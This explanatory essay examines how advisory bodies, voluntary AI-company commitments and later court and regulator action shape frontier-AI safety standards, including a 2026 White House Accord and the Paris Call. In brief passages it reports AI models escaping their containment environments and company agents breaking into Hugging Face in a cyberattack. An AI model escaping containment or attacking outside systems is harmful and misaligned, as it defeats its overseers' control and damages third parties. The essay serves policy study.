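# How non-binding advisory bodies set standards for judging AI companies' voluntary commitments

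## What have AI companies promised, and who sets the standards?

Companies that build advanced AI systems have repeatedly and publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and publish what they find. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning no law required the companies to make them. They mainly cover frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Between July 2023 and December 2026, two American presidents, the governments of Britain, South Korea and France, and King Charles III were involved in such commitments.

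A promise of this sort is hard to judge on its own. If a company promises "robust" testing, someone has to define "robust" before anyone can tell whether the company kept its promise. This task often falls to a non-binding body, which is a panel, association or institute that can make recommendations but cannot give orders or punish. Its advice can become a reference standard, a published description of good conduct with which others later compare a company's behaviour. A usable reference standard consists of criteria, each of which pairs a testable requirement with the evidence that would show whether the company met it, but so far the field has more promises than criteria.

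### Four separate jobs

Holding a company to a promise involves four jobs, which news reports tend to treat as one. The company makes the promise. Someone writes a standard that defines what the promise requires. An assessor, who may be an auditor, a researcher, a journalist, a regulator or a court, compares the company's conduct with the standard. If the conduct falls short, someone imposes a consequence, such as a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

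Different bodies can make a commitment, set the standard for it, assess compliance and impose consequences. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the official text of an agreement between governments and AI companies, the signatories commit to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. The company makes the promise, the national authority writes or chooses the standard, and an outside evaluator assesses compliance. The governments left the consequences for later, recognising only that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. A legislature would therefore have to create the liability, and a court would have to apply it.

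The Paris signatories committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, building on frameworks already in use. Much of the work of writing the standards still had to be done. Distinguishing between making promises and setting standards helps avoid the common mistake of hearing that companies have "signed up to standards" and assuming that those standards already exist.

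### Who writes the standards

Governments sometimes appoint experts to set these standards. The European Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and companies then decided whether to sign it. According to the IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the code is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts could not compel anyone, but their advice is backed by the Act's legally binding duties. California has also convened expert groups on frontier AI.

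An industry can also set up its own body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, saying that safety standards and evaluations needed more work and that the Forum would be one place to do it. The founding companies kept control of its charter, governance and funding, under an executive board. An advisory board of people from varied backgrounds was to help guide strategy, and the founders planned to consult governments and civil society. This arrangement draws on the people who know most about testing frontier models, because they build them, but it also means that the companies fund a body whose standards others may use to judge them.

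The intergovernmental example is the United Nations' 39-member advisory body on AI, which was created in 2023 and published its final report in September 2024. Mukherjee, in *UN advisory body makes seven recommendations for governing AI*, lists the proposals: a panel to supply impartial scientific knowledge, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a capacity development network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office to coordinate the rest. All seven are for states and the UN to set up. They include no instructions for companies, and an assessor could not use them to grade one. The scientific panel might still matter to assessors one day, because it was meant to narrow the gap in knowledge between AI laboratories and everyone else.

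Charities sometimes act as conveners. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes good relations between the United States and Europe, had no official authority over AI companies. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that in 2026 the foundation facilitated discussions among the companies after a reception hosted by King Charles in Scotland, then released the resulting principles. Its influence came from its ability to bring people together, and in this case much of that ability came from the King's involvement.

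### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration worked out the first big set of promises with AI companies in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to them in July, and eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight undertakings. Companies would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find faults, a practice known as red-teaming, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to the possibility that a model might copy itself. They would share information about dangers with one another and with governments, guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models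 can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and cancer.

AI companies' voluntary commitments vary widely in how much they constrain a company. Anyone can check whether a company kept a promise to publish a report on a new model, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that it had broken a promise to help with society's greatest challenges.

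The companies promised to publish a report on each significant new public release, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's important limitations, its effects on matters such as fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The promise applied only to models "overall more powerful" than the company's most advanced existing model, and companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. The document did not require anyone to report on whether a company had kept the eight promises, and it named no assessor, though outside researchers have since scored the companies on their own initiative. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

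The companies also promised to establish or join a forum where they could develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. Four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum within days.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, co-hosts of a summit in Seoul, brokered and announced a second set of voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a public archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen organisations. Besides American companies, they include Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

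The Seoul commitments centered on a safety framework that each signatory would write for itself and publish by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would state which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It had to include thresholds, or levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. The company would then monitor how close its models came to a threshold, explain which safeguards would keep them below it, and set out in advance what it would do if a model crossed it. In the extreme case, the signatories committed not to develop or deploy a model at all.

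This promise is much more demanding than those of 2023, but it left the companies to write the standard themselves. Each chose its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" that might include its home government, and could revise its approach later if it published its reasons. Two companies could therefore both keep their word while tolerating quite different levels of risk. An assessor can check whether a company follows its own framework, but the Seoul text sets no common threshold for comparing companies.

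The signatories agreed to report publicly on how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking whether they follow their frameworks, so a company can satisfy that clause by stating that no outsiders do.

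### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary text. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, which other accounts call SpaceXAI or SpaceX. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside the environments meant to contain them.

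Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
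- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal teams and from the external auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they report.

External auditors can establish that a company's controls operate as the company intended, but they need a standard to judge whether those controls are good. The six companies agreed to meet regularly and set their own standards and best practices for AI safety. A separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI is still at the planning stage.

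Under the Accord, reporting is internal and goes to each company's board. Neither Mascellino nor Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, mentions any duty to publish. Eastland reports that the agreement took shape at a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, had already committed to independent evaluators. For those companies at least, part of the Accord repeated an existing promise. The Accord uses "should" throughout and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the measures later.

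For two months the Accord had no timetable. On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies, and the White House announced dates. The milestones below come from CNA's report of the White House statement.

| Layer of control | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
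| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have the committee meet and review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

Dates make a promise much easier to check, and few voluntary commitments on AI have them. The order of these dates is a little odd, though, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will examine. Those standards are also "internal", which suggests six sets of them, and CNA's account contains no date for the shared standards that the companies promised in September. Of the five milestones, only the announcement of a process is necessarily public. A company could hire an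 auditor or convene a board committee without anyone outside knowing.

### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after the Accord, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about fifty participants, many of whom joined by video. It ended with a joint declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency issued in the name of policy makers, researchers and developers.

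Accounts differ on how many companies signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted ten, as did BetaKit, while ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) mentioned seven, the number of companies whose executives attended the meeting. The official copies also differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists ten companies and six governments, with a note that the list was still changing. The Dutch government's copy from the following day lists nine companies and nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch copy is later, and its list of priorities includes the word "verification", as the French original does and the Canadian copy does not. Nine is therefore the better figure: Anthropic,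 Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It is unclear why Sakana AI dropped off the list.

On paper, the Paris signatories accepted more public reporting than the Accord's signatories did. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with existing arrangements. The declaration sets no deadline for any of these commitments and doesn't specify who will run the repository.

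Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement's content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His complaint is about assessment and consequences, and the text supports him on both. The statement's coverage is also a weakness, because the United States and China did not sign it, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the Accord's six companies that did.

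### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent and loosest text is a set of ten principles for AI that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, the day after the White House meeting on milestones. The principles are named after the Scottish house where he had gathered technology executives in September. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop them, according to the Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation said they were not intended to prescribe a regulatory system.

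Some of the ten are statements of value, such as that AI should serve people and the environment and that its benefits and burdens should fall fairly. Others are closer to rules. One, quoted by The National, is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) describes two more: decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, must remain real human decisions, and red lines on bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement.

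It is unclear whether the companies have promised anything here. LBC reported that they "agreed on" the principles. Freedom Bunker, a minor outlet whose account deserves some caution, adds that none of them formally signed and that the principles carry no reporting requirement; royal sources pointed instead to the companies' part in the drafting and their attendance at the reception as signs of support. This is weak evidence of a commitment. Huang, for example, joined the September meeting but did not attend the launch, although other Nvidia representatives did. An assessor who wanted to hold Nvidia to the principles would first have to show that the company had accepted them.

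## How can advice without legal force change what a company does?

A non-binding body cannot fine a company or stop it releasing a product, so its advice matters only if other people act on it. Advice changes conduct in five steps. First, a body publishes a standard. Second, companies accept it, or outsiders measure them by it anyway. Third, evidence about their conduct becomes available. Fourth, an assessor compares this evidence with the standard and finds that a company has fallen short. Fifth, someone with influence over that company reacts, for instance by cancelling a contract or proposing a law. A company that expects such a reaction may comply before anyone finds that it has fallen short.

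A failure at any of these steps leaves the company free to ignore the advice.

### Where the chain breaks

A standard may be too vague to apply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, asked which agency or document would determine whether a company's internal controls are "robust" under the Accord. So far none does, and assessors will have little beyond the word itself to guide them until the signatories publish the shared standards they promised.

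Companies may also decline to accept a standard. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Anyone can still compare such a company's conduct with a published standard, but the criticism is weaker because an assessor can say only that the company falls short of good practice, not that it broke its word. The Cato Institute raises the harder case of a new laboratory that reaches the frontier without having signed anything. Courts might come to treat the Accord's measures as industry custom and hold the newcomer to them, but that would take time.

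Outsiders need evidence to judge a company against even a clear and widely accepted standard. Lenox (2003) observes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that outsiders often cannot see how a company treats the environment, and that the few reliable measures are ambiguous and hard to compare. AI companies are at least as opaque, since they train and test their models on computers that outsiders cannot inspect.

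Employees can partly make up for a lack of legal force. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments can combine persuasion with punishment, describes nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia in which a staff member nearly always gave the inspectors a useful tip. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask the inspector to insist on it. Unlike these inspectors, a panel that only publishes recommendations has no legal powers and gives employees no official to talk to.

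An assessor also needs an agreed way to test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore examine similar controls, run different tests and reach opposite verdicts. A company that receives the worse verdict can dismiss it as a disagreement about method.

### Who can react

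According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the Accord's measures are meant to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in advanced AI. Customers can switch to another supplier or write a standard into their contracts. Investors can sell their shares or press the board for answers, and insurers can charge more or refuse cover. Employees can leave. Competitors can advertise their own compliance and complain that a rival is saving money by not complying. Legislators can turn the recommendation into law.

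These people do not have equal power over a company. A government department that buys AI for thousands of staff can demand audit reports, while an individual subscriber can do little more than cancel. Lenox adds that campaigners' boycotts, lawsuits and protests reduce sales, make it harder to hire good people and take up managers' time.

Companies may respond to more than financial pressure. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on interviews with executives of large corporations that had been through public scandals. Serious financial damage was uncommon, and so was the fear of it, but the executives cared deeply about the bad publicity and regarded their own and their company's reputation as priceless. The book concedes that executives have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way. It also reports some behaviour that fits this, such as for-profit nursing homes agreeing to expensive improvements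 in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone.

### What a standard adds to a bare promise

Without a standard, a critic who thinks a company tested a model badly first has to win an argument about what the company's promise meant. If a respected panel has already published a particular step as a criterion, the critic only has to show that the company skipped it, and the company then has to explain why. Some codes make this an explicit rule, known as "comply or explain", which lets a company depart from a recommendation if it says so publicly and gives its reasons.

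A published criterion also gives critics a common test. Without one, a journalist, an investor and a senator with different ideas of safe conduct will make different complaints, and the company can answer whichever is easiest. If all three use the same criterion, the company has to answer the same complaint each time.

Comparison between companies may matter even more. Lenox sorts outsiders' reactions by whether they can assess a company's performance and whether they can tell it apart from its competitors. When they can do neither, they tend to attack the biggest or most visible company. When they can assess one company but have nothing comparable from its rivals, they may ignore what it discloses or even use it against the company. They respond to real differences between companies only when they can both assess companies and tell them apart.

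An AI developer that publishes worrying test results may look more dangerous than a rival that has the same problem and keeps quiet, so candour can hurt a company that acts alone. If both publish results from the same tests in the same format, readers can see that they share the problem, and the first to disclose it no longer looks worse. The Paris signatories promised a standardised format of this kind, which Global News thought would be clearer than the cryptic warnings that AI companies often issue about their own models.

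### When compliance pays

The incentives fit into a short inequality. A company complies if

C < q × s × L

where C is the cost of complying, q is the chance that someone notices a departure from the standard, s is the chance that an assessor judges a noticed departure to be a breach, and L is the loss that follows from that judgement. This is the author's simplification, and every figure in the table is invented.

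| Situation | q | s | L | Expected loss from departing | Decision when C = $50m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little evidence, vague standard | 0.2 | 0.3 | $200m | $12m | Depart |
| Good evidence, vague standard | 0.6 | 0.3 | $200m | $36m | Depart |
| Little evidence, clear standard | 0.2 | 0.8 | $200m | $32m | Depart |
| Good evidence, clear standard | 0.6 | 0.8 | $200m | $96m | Comply |
| Good evidence, clear standard, weak reaction | 0.6 | 0.8 | $60m | $28.8m | Depart |

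Better evidence and a clearer standard would together raise this company's expected loss from not complying from $12 million to $96 million, well above the $50 million cost of complying. Neither would be enough alone to change its decision. Even both together would not be enough if the audience were too indifferent to inflict a loss of more than $60 million. At the improved odds of detection and judgement, compliance pays only if L, the loss the audience would inflict, exceeds about $104 million.

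A non-binding body can influence q and s considerably by asking companies to publish evidence and by wording its criteria so that reasonable people agree on what counts as a breach. It has much less influence over L, which depends on customers, legislators and everyone else who might react. A well-drafted standard can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to its drafting.

The inequality also assumes that a company that complies is safe from criticism, which may not be true if a criterion is badly worded. Suppose a compliant company still has a one-in-four chance of being wrongly condemned and losing $200 million. Its expected loss is then $50 million. Complying reduces its expected loss by only $46 million, from $96 million to $50 million, which is less than compliance costs. So a standard has to expose companies that don't meet it while protecting compliant companies from wrongful criticism.

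Similar reasoning applies to agreements between governments. Guzman (2003) argues that states can make their commitments more credible by signing a formal treaty, accepting compulsory dispute settlement or setting up monitoring, because each of these makes a state lose more by breaking the agreement. Monitoring corresponds roughly to q and a dispute procedure to s. The designers of a voluntary standard can include both, although a company has to agree to them.

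### Why choose soft law at all?

Scholars of international relations have long explained why parties might choose soft law, meaning commitments that fall short of full legal force, even if binding rules would do more to deter misconduct. They describe an agreement by three properties: how strongly it obliges the parties, how precisely it states what they must do, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Hard law is strong on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation, while soft law is weaker on one or more.

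Weaker agreements have advantages. Parties can conclude them sooner, compromise even when they want different things, and keep more control over their own affairs. They can also learn from experience before committing to details that may turn out to be wrong. This matters especially for AI, where a demanding test may become trivial within a year.

The theory is about states, but its point that the three properties can vary separately applies well to companies too. A voluntary standard by definition imposes no legal obligation, but its drafters can still make it precise and let an independent assessor interpret it. The Accord is non-binding because it is voluntary, but it did not also have to be imprecise.

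Soft law can also hinder hard law. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that the two often work against each other in international affairs, though scholars had treated them almost exclusively as alternatives or complements. For example, a company facing a strict legal proposal could cite a looser voluntary text as proof that the problem is already being handled.

### Persuasion with a threat behind it

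Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator should start with persuasion, punish a company that takes advantage of this, and forgive it once it cooperates again. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. It works on a company that cares only about profit, because cheating brings punishment and cooperation brings lenient treatment. It also works on managers who want to behave responsibly, because it doesn't alienate them by treating them as criminals from the start. In Ayres and Braithwaite's account, most managers have both motives.

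The regulator needs a range of penalties for this, which the book pictures as a pyramid. Most of the activity is persuasion, which forms the base. Above it come a warning letter, a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent revocation. The steps in between matter because a regulator whose only penalty is to close a company down will almost never use it, and companies know this. But the severest penalties matter too, because the tougher the penalties a regulator can ultimately impose, the less often it should need them.

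A non-binding body works entirely at the base of this pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies that think only of profit will take advantage of a regulator that never does more than persuade. They also argue that persuasion fails, even with penalties in reserve, when the company and the regulator will never deal with each other again. This is less of a problem with AI companies, because they release models repeatedly and an assessor who is disappointed by one release can be stricter about the next.

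Under enforced self-regulation, the book's middle course, each company writes its own rules, and a public authority ratifies them and enforces them if the company fails to. Recent AI policy partly resembles this arrangement. Under the Seoul commitments, companies write their own safety frameworks, but the text provides for no authority to approve or enforce them.

The Accord also leaves unclear what the government could do if persuasion fails. The Cato Institute complains that the text does not say which penalties the government could impose, or whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. It fears that the executive could punish companies with little justification. Ayres and Braithwaite's argument suggests a further problem, because companies can respond sensibly to a pyramid only if they know its steps. A company that cannot predict the penalty may be frightened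 but still not know what to do.

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business essay by the management scholar Andrew King, says that effective self-regulation programmes discipline their members through either the threat of government regulation or the coercive power of non-governmental organisations. The evidence therefore doesn't quite support the scholars who say that self-regulation works only under a credible threat of law. The essay adds that programmes need clear and impartial checks on compliance, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to carry them out.

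Members of some groups have also disciplined one another. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and medieval traders who expelled cheats from the Champagne fairs. Modern companies can do little of this, because the law forbids them to destroy a rival's property and antitrust law forbids them to boycott a rival together. And a company that dislikes a voluntary programme's penalties can leave. An AI industry body will therefore probably need outside pressure, and governments are the most obvious source.

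Braithwaite proposes giving a third party, such as a citizens' group, real power in the regulatory process to keep regulators and companies from growing too close. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues that without such a party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. Most AI agreements so far are between companies and governments, with civil society either observing or absent.

### The case against relying on advice

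When one company has a serious accident, the public, the press and the government may blame the whole industry, so each company's caution also protects its competitors. A company can therefore benefit from the industry's good name without helping to earn it, which economists call free riding. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems of this sort in the chemical industry's self-regulation scheme.

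Suppose, again with invented figures, that a breach costs six companies $600 million, split evenly, so the company responsible loses $100 million. Even with good evidence and a clear standard, its expected loss is $48 million, just below the $50 million cost of complying. It therefore departs from the standard, even though the expected loss to all six companies together is $288 million.

A voluntary programme can survive free riding. Lenox notes that some companies will do their share even while others shirk, provided that membership is less of a burden than the regulation or public anger they would face if the programme collapsed. This description best fits large and visible companies. Consistent with this, Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public or government regards as untrustworthy or unsafe.

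A respected programme may also attract the wrong companies. Membership suggests good conduct and may help a company defend itself in court, and these benefits are worth most to a company with something to hide. Economists call this adverse selection. According to Lenox, dirtier companies were generally more likely to join the chemical industry's programme. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, studies that programme in detail. Members may also make less effort once they have joined, which is known as moral hazard. An assessor can therefore learn very little about safety from a long list of signatories unless someone checks the members and can expel those that fall short.

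The hardest objection to answer is that the audience may not react. A customer who is happy with an AI model's price and performance may never look at a safety score. Lenox cites surveys in which environmental impact influenced purchases in at least some parts of the American economy, but buyers of AI may not feel the same way about biological or cyber risks. Like pollution, many of the dangers covered by AI companies' commitments mostly harm people who aren't the company's customers. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may not be customers or shareholders of its developer, so they can't put pressure on it by cancelling a subscription or selling shares. They can sue or complain to their representatives, but those options depend on courts and legislatures.

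## How do courts and regulators use voluntary standards?

People harmed by an AI model can sometimes sue its developer, and a government agency can sue on the public's behalf. Neither can enforce a voluntary standard directly, because an advisory panel's recommendations are not law. The standard matters in court only when an existing legal rule makes it relevant. It can become relevant because a company told the public that it follows the standard, because a court needs to know what a careful company would have done, or because a legislature has written the standard into a statute.

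### Deception: claiming to follow a code

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the consumer protection agency that enforces it. Under the agency's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), it must show that a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that the matter was material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was actually deceived. It presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims as material if they significantly involve safety.

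An advisory body's code can supply the detail that such a case needs. When a company says "We follow the industry code," the code spells out what customers can expect from the company.

The government used a code in this way against Google in 2012. Google belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body whose code required members to post a clear notice of what data they collected and how they used it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2012), filed at the FTC's request, alleged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, small files that track browsing, and had then used invisible software code to get around those settings. Two of the three counts concerned these assurances. The third alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the industry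 code, because it had not disclosed the practice. Government lawyers could compare Google's conduct with the code's text instead of arguing about what a fair advertiser ought to disclose.

The case is a weaker precedent than it appears, because the third count, about the code, rested on an earlier FTC order and did not allege a new breach of Section 5. Google had accepted that order in 2011 to settle a case over its social network, Google Buzz. The order barred Google from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy and security programmes or "any other compliance program sponsored by the government or any other entity". The penalties, which could reach $16,000 per violation, also rested on the order.

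Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, which the FTC (2012) called a record for a breach of one of its orders. Google denied any violation, and the FTC noted that a complaint is not a finding that the defendant broke the law. The case therefore shows that government lawyers will cite an alleged breach of a voluntary code, but not that they would win at trial.

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, told the court that the penalty was too small. It calculated that the legal maximum would exceed $3 billion even if only one in a thousand Safari users had seen the false assurance. The judge approved the settlement anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2012) noted that the complaint alleged no monetary harm to consumers and no significant revenue for Google from the cookies. The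 FTC's chairman said that companies that break their promises would pay many times what compliance would have cost. That may be true, but the penalty was less than six hours of Google's 2011 advertising revenue, which totaled $36.5 billion.

### Could the FTC enforce the Accord?

The FTC's power to punish companies for breaking their word comes from Section 5, which is much older than the White House Accord. Publishing the commitments gives the agency a statement to compare with a company's conduct, but the agency would still have to prove every element of deception. The Cato Institute and several other commentators are therefore only partly right to argue that the companies enabled the FTC to punish them by making their commitments public.

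Some parts of the Accord would be hard to use. Its measures are things companies "should" do, which a reasonable reader might take as aspirations. A promise of "robust" controls comes close to puffery, the legal term for obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, but it once rejected that defense from a company that had sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", because the company's other claims encouraged buyers to believe it.

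The milestones of December 2026 would be easier to use. If a company announced that it had hired an external auditor when it had not, that would be a false statement of fact. The FTC might still struggle to show that the statement affected anyone's choice of chatbot, since few subscribers will have read the Accord. The agency would have a better case if the company had repeated the claim in its advertising, or in sales material for banks and hospitals, whose buyers care about audits.

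Even a successful case might not cost the company much at first. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception. It usually obtains an order first, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Google, for example, was placed under an order in 2011 and penalized in 2012. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' money in a first case.

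Google might now face penalties sooner than the other signatories. Its 2011 order requires regular privacy assessments for twenty years, and the clause about compliance programmes is broad enough that the FTC could try to apply it to the Accord. If Google falsely claimed to comply with the Accord, the agency might seek penalties straight away. Google would presumably reply that the order is about privacy and that a short statement of principles is not a compliance programme. No court has considered the question. Facebook, now Meta, accepted a similar clause covering private codes, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra, but the FTC rewrote the company's order in 2020.

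It is also unclear whether the FTC wants this role. When Trump listed the authorities that could deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the administration's AI task force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

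### What the FTC is investigating

The FTC confirmed an inquiry into AI companies on 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer, so the Accord cannot have been its original basis.

A senior official told ABC News that the FTC's inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than fifty pages long. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials would be useful in a deception case because investigators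 could compare what the companies told customers with the incident records.

On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of early November it had announced no legal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The demands show only what information the agency is seeking and are not accusations.

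To win an unfairness case, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC does not have to show that the company broke a promise, so a company that had made no voluntary commitments could still lose. The agency could cite a published standard as evidence that a safer practice was available.

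### State attorneys general

States have gone further than the FTC. Their consumer protection laws often resemble Section 5, but many allow penalties for a first violation. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). In October, eight more attorneys general each sued the company in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), these suits allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users.

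The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", along with posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. A court could easily dismiss the mission statement as puffery. The assurance to parents is more specific, addresses a particular group and concerns a product they can refuse. Florida brings no federal claims, but it cites federal statutes as standards that inform its state-law claims. A lawyer could try to cite an advisory body's standard in much the same way.

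California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July cyberattack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies. If California can prove this, it will not need an outside panel to define good conduct, because OpenAI's own policies already define it. The state is seeking penalties and an order requiring safe testing, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

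OpenAI replied that it had investigated the attack openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which reports this response, notes that no court has tested the allegations. Defendants in negligence cases often argue that everyone in their industry has the same problem, with mixed success.

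### Negligence: what would a careful company do?

A claimant in a negligence case must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. A voluntary standard mainly helps with the second element, because it gives the court an informed view of what careful companies do and can show that a risk was well known and a precaution available.

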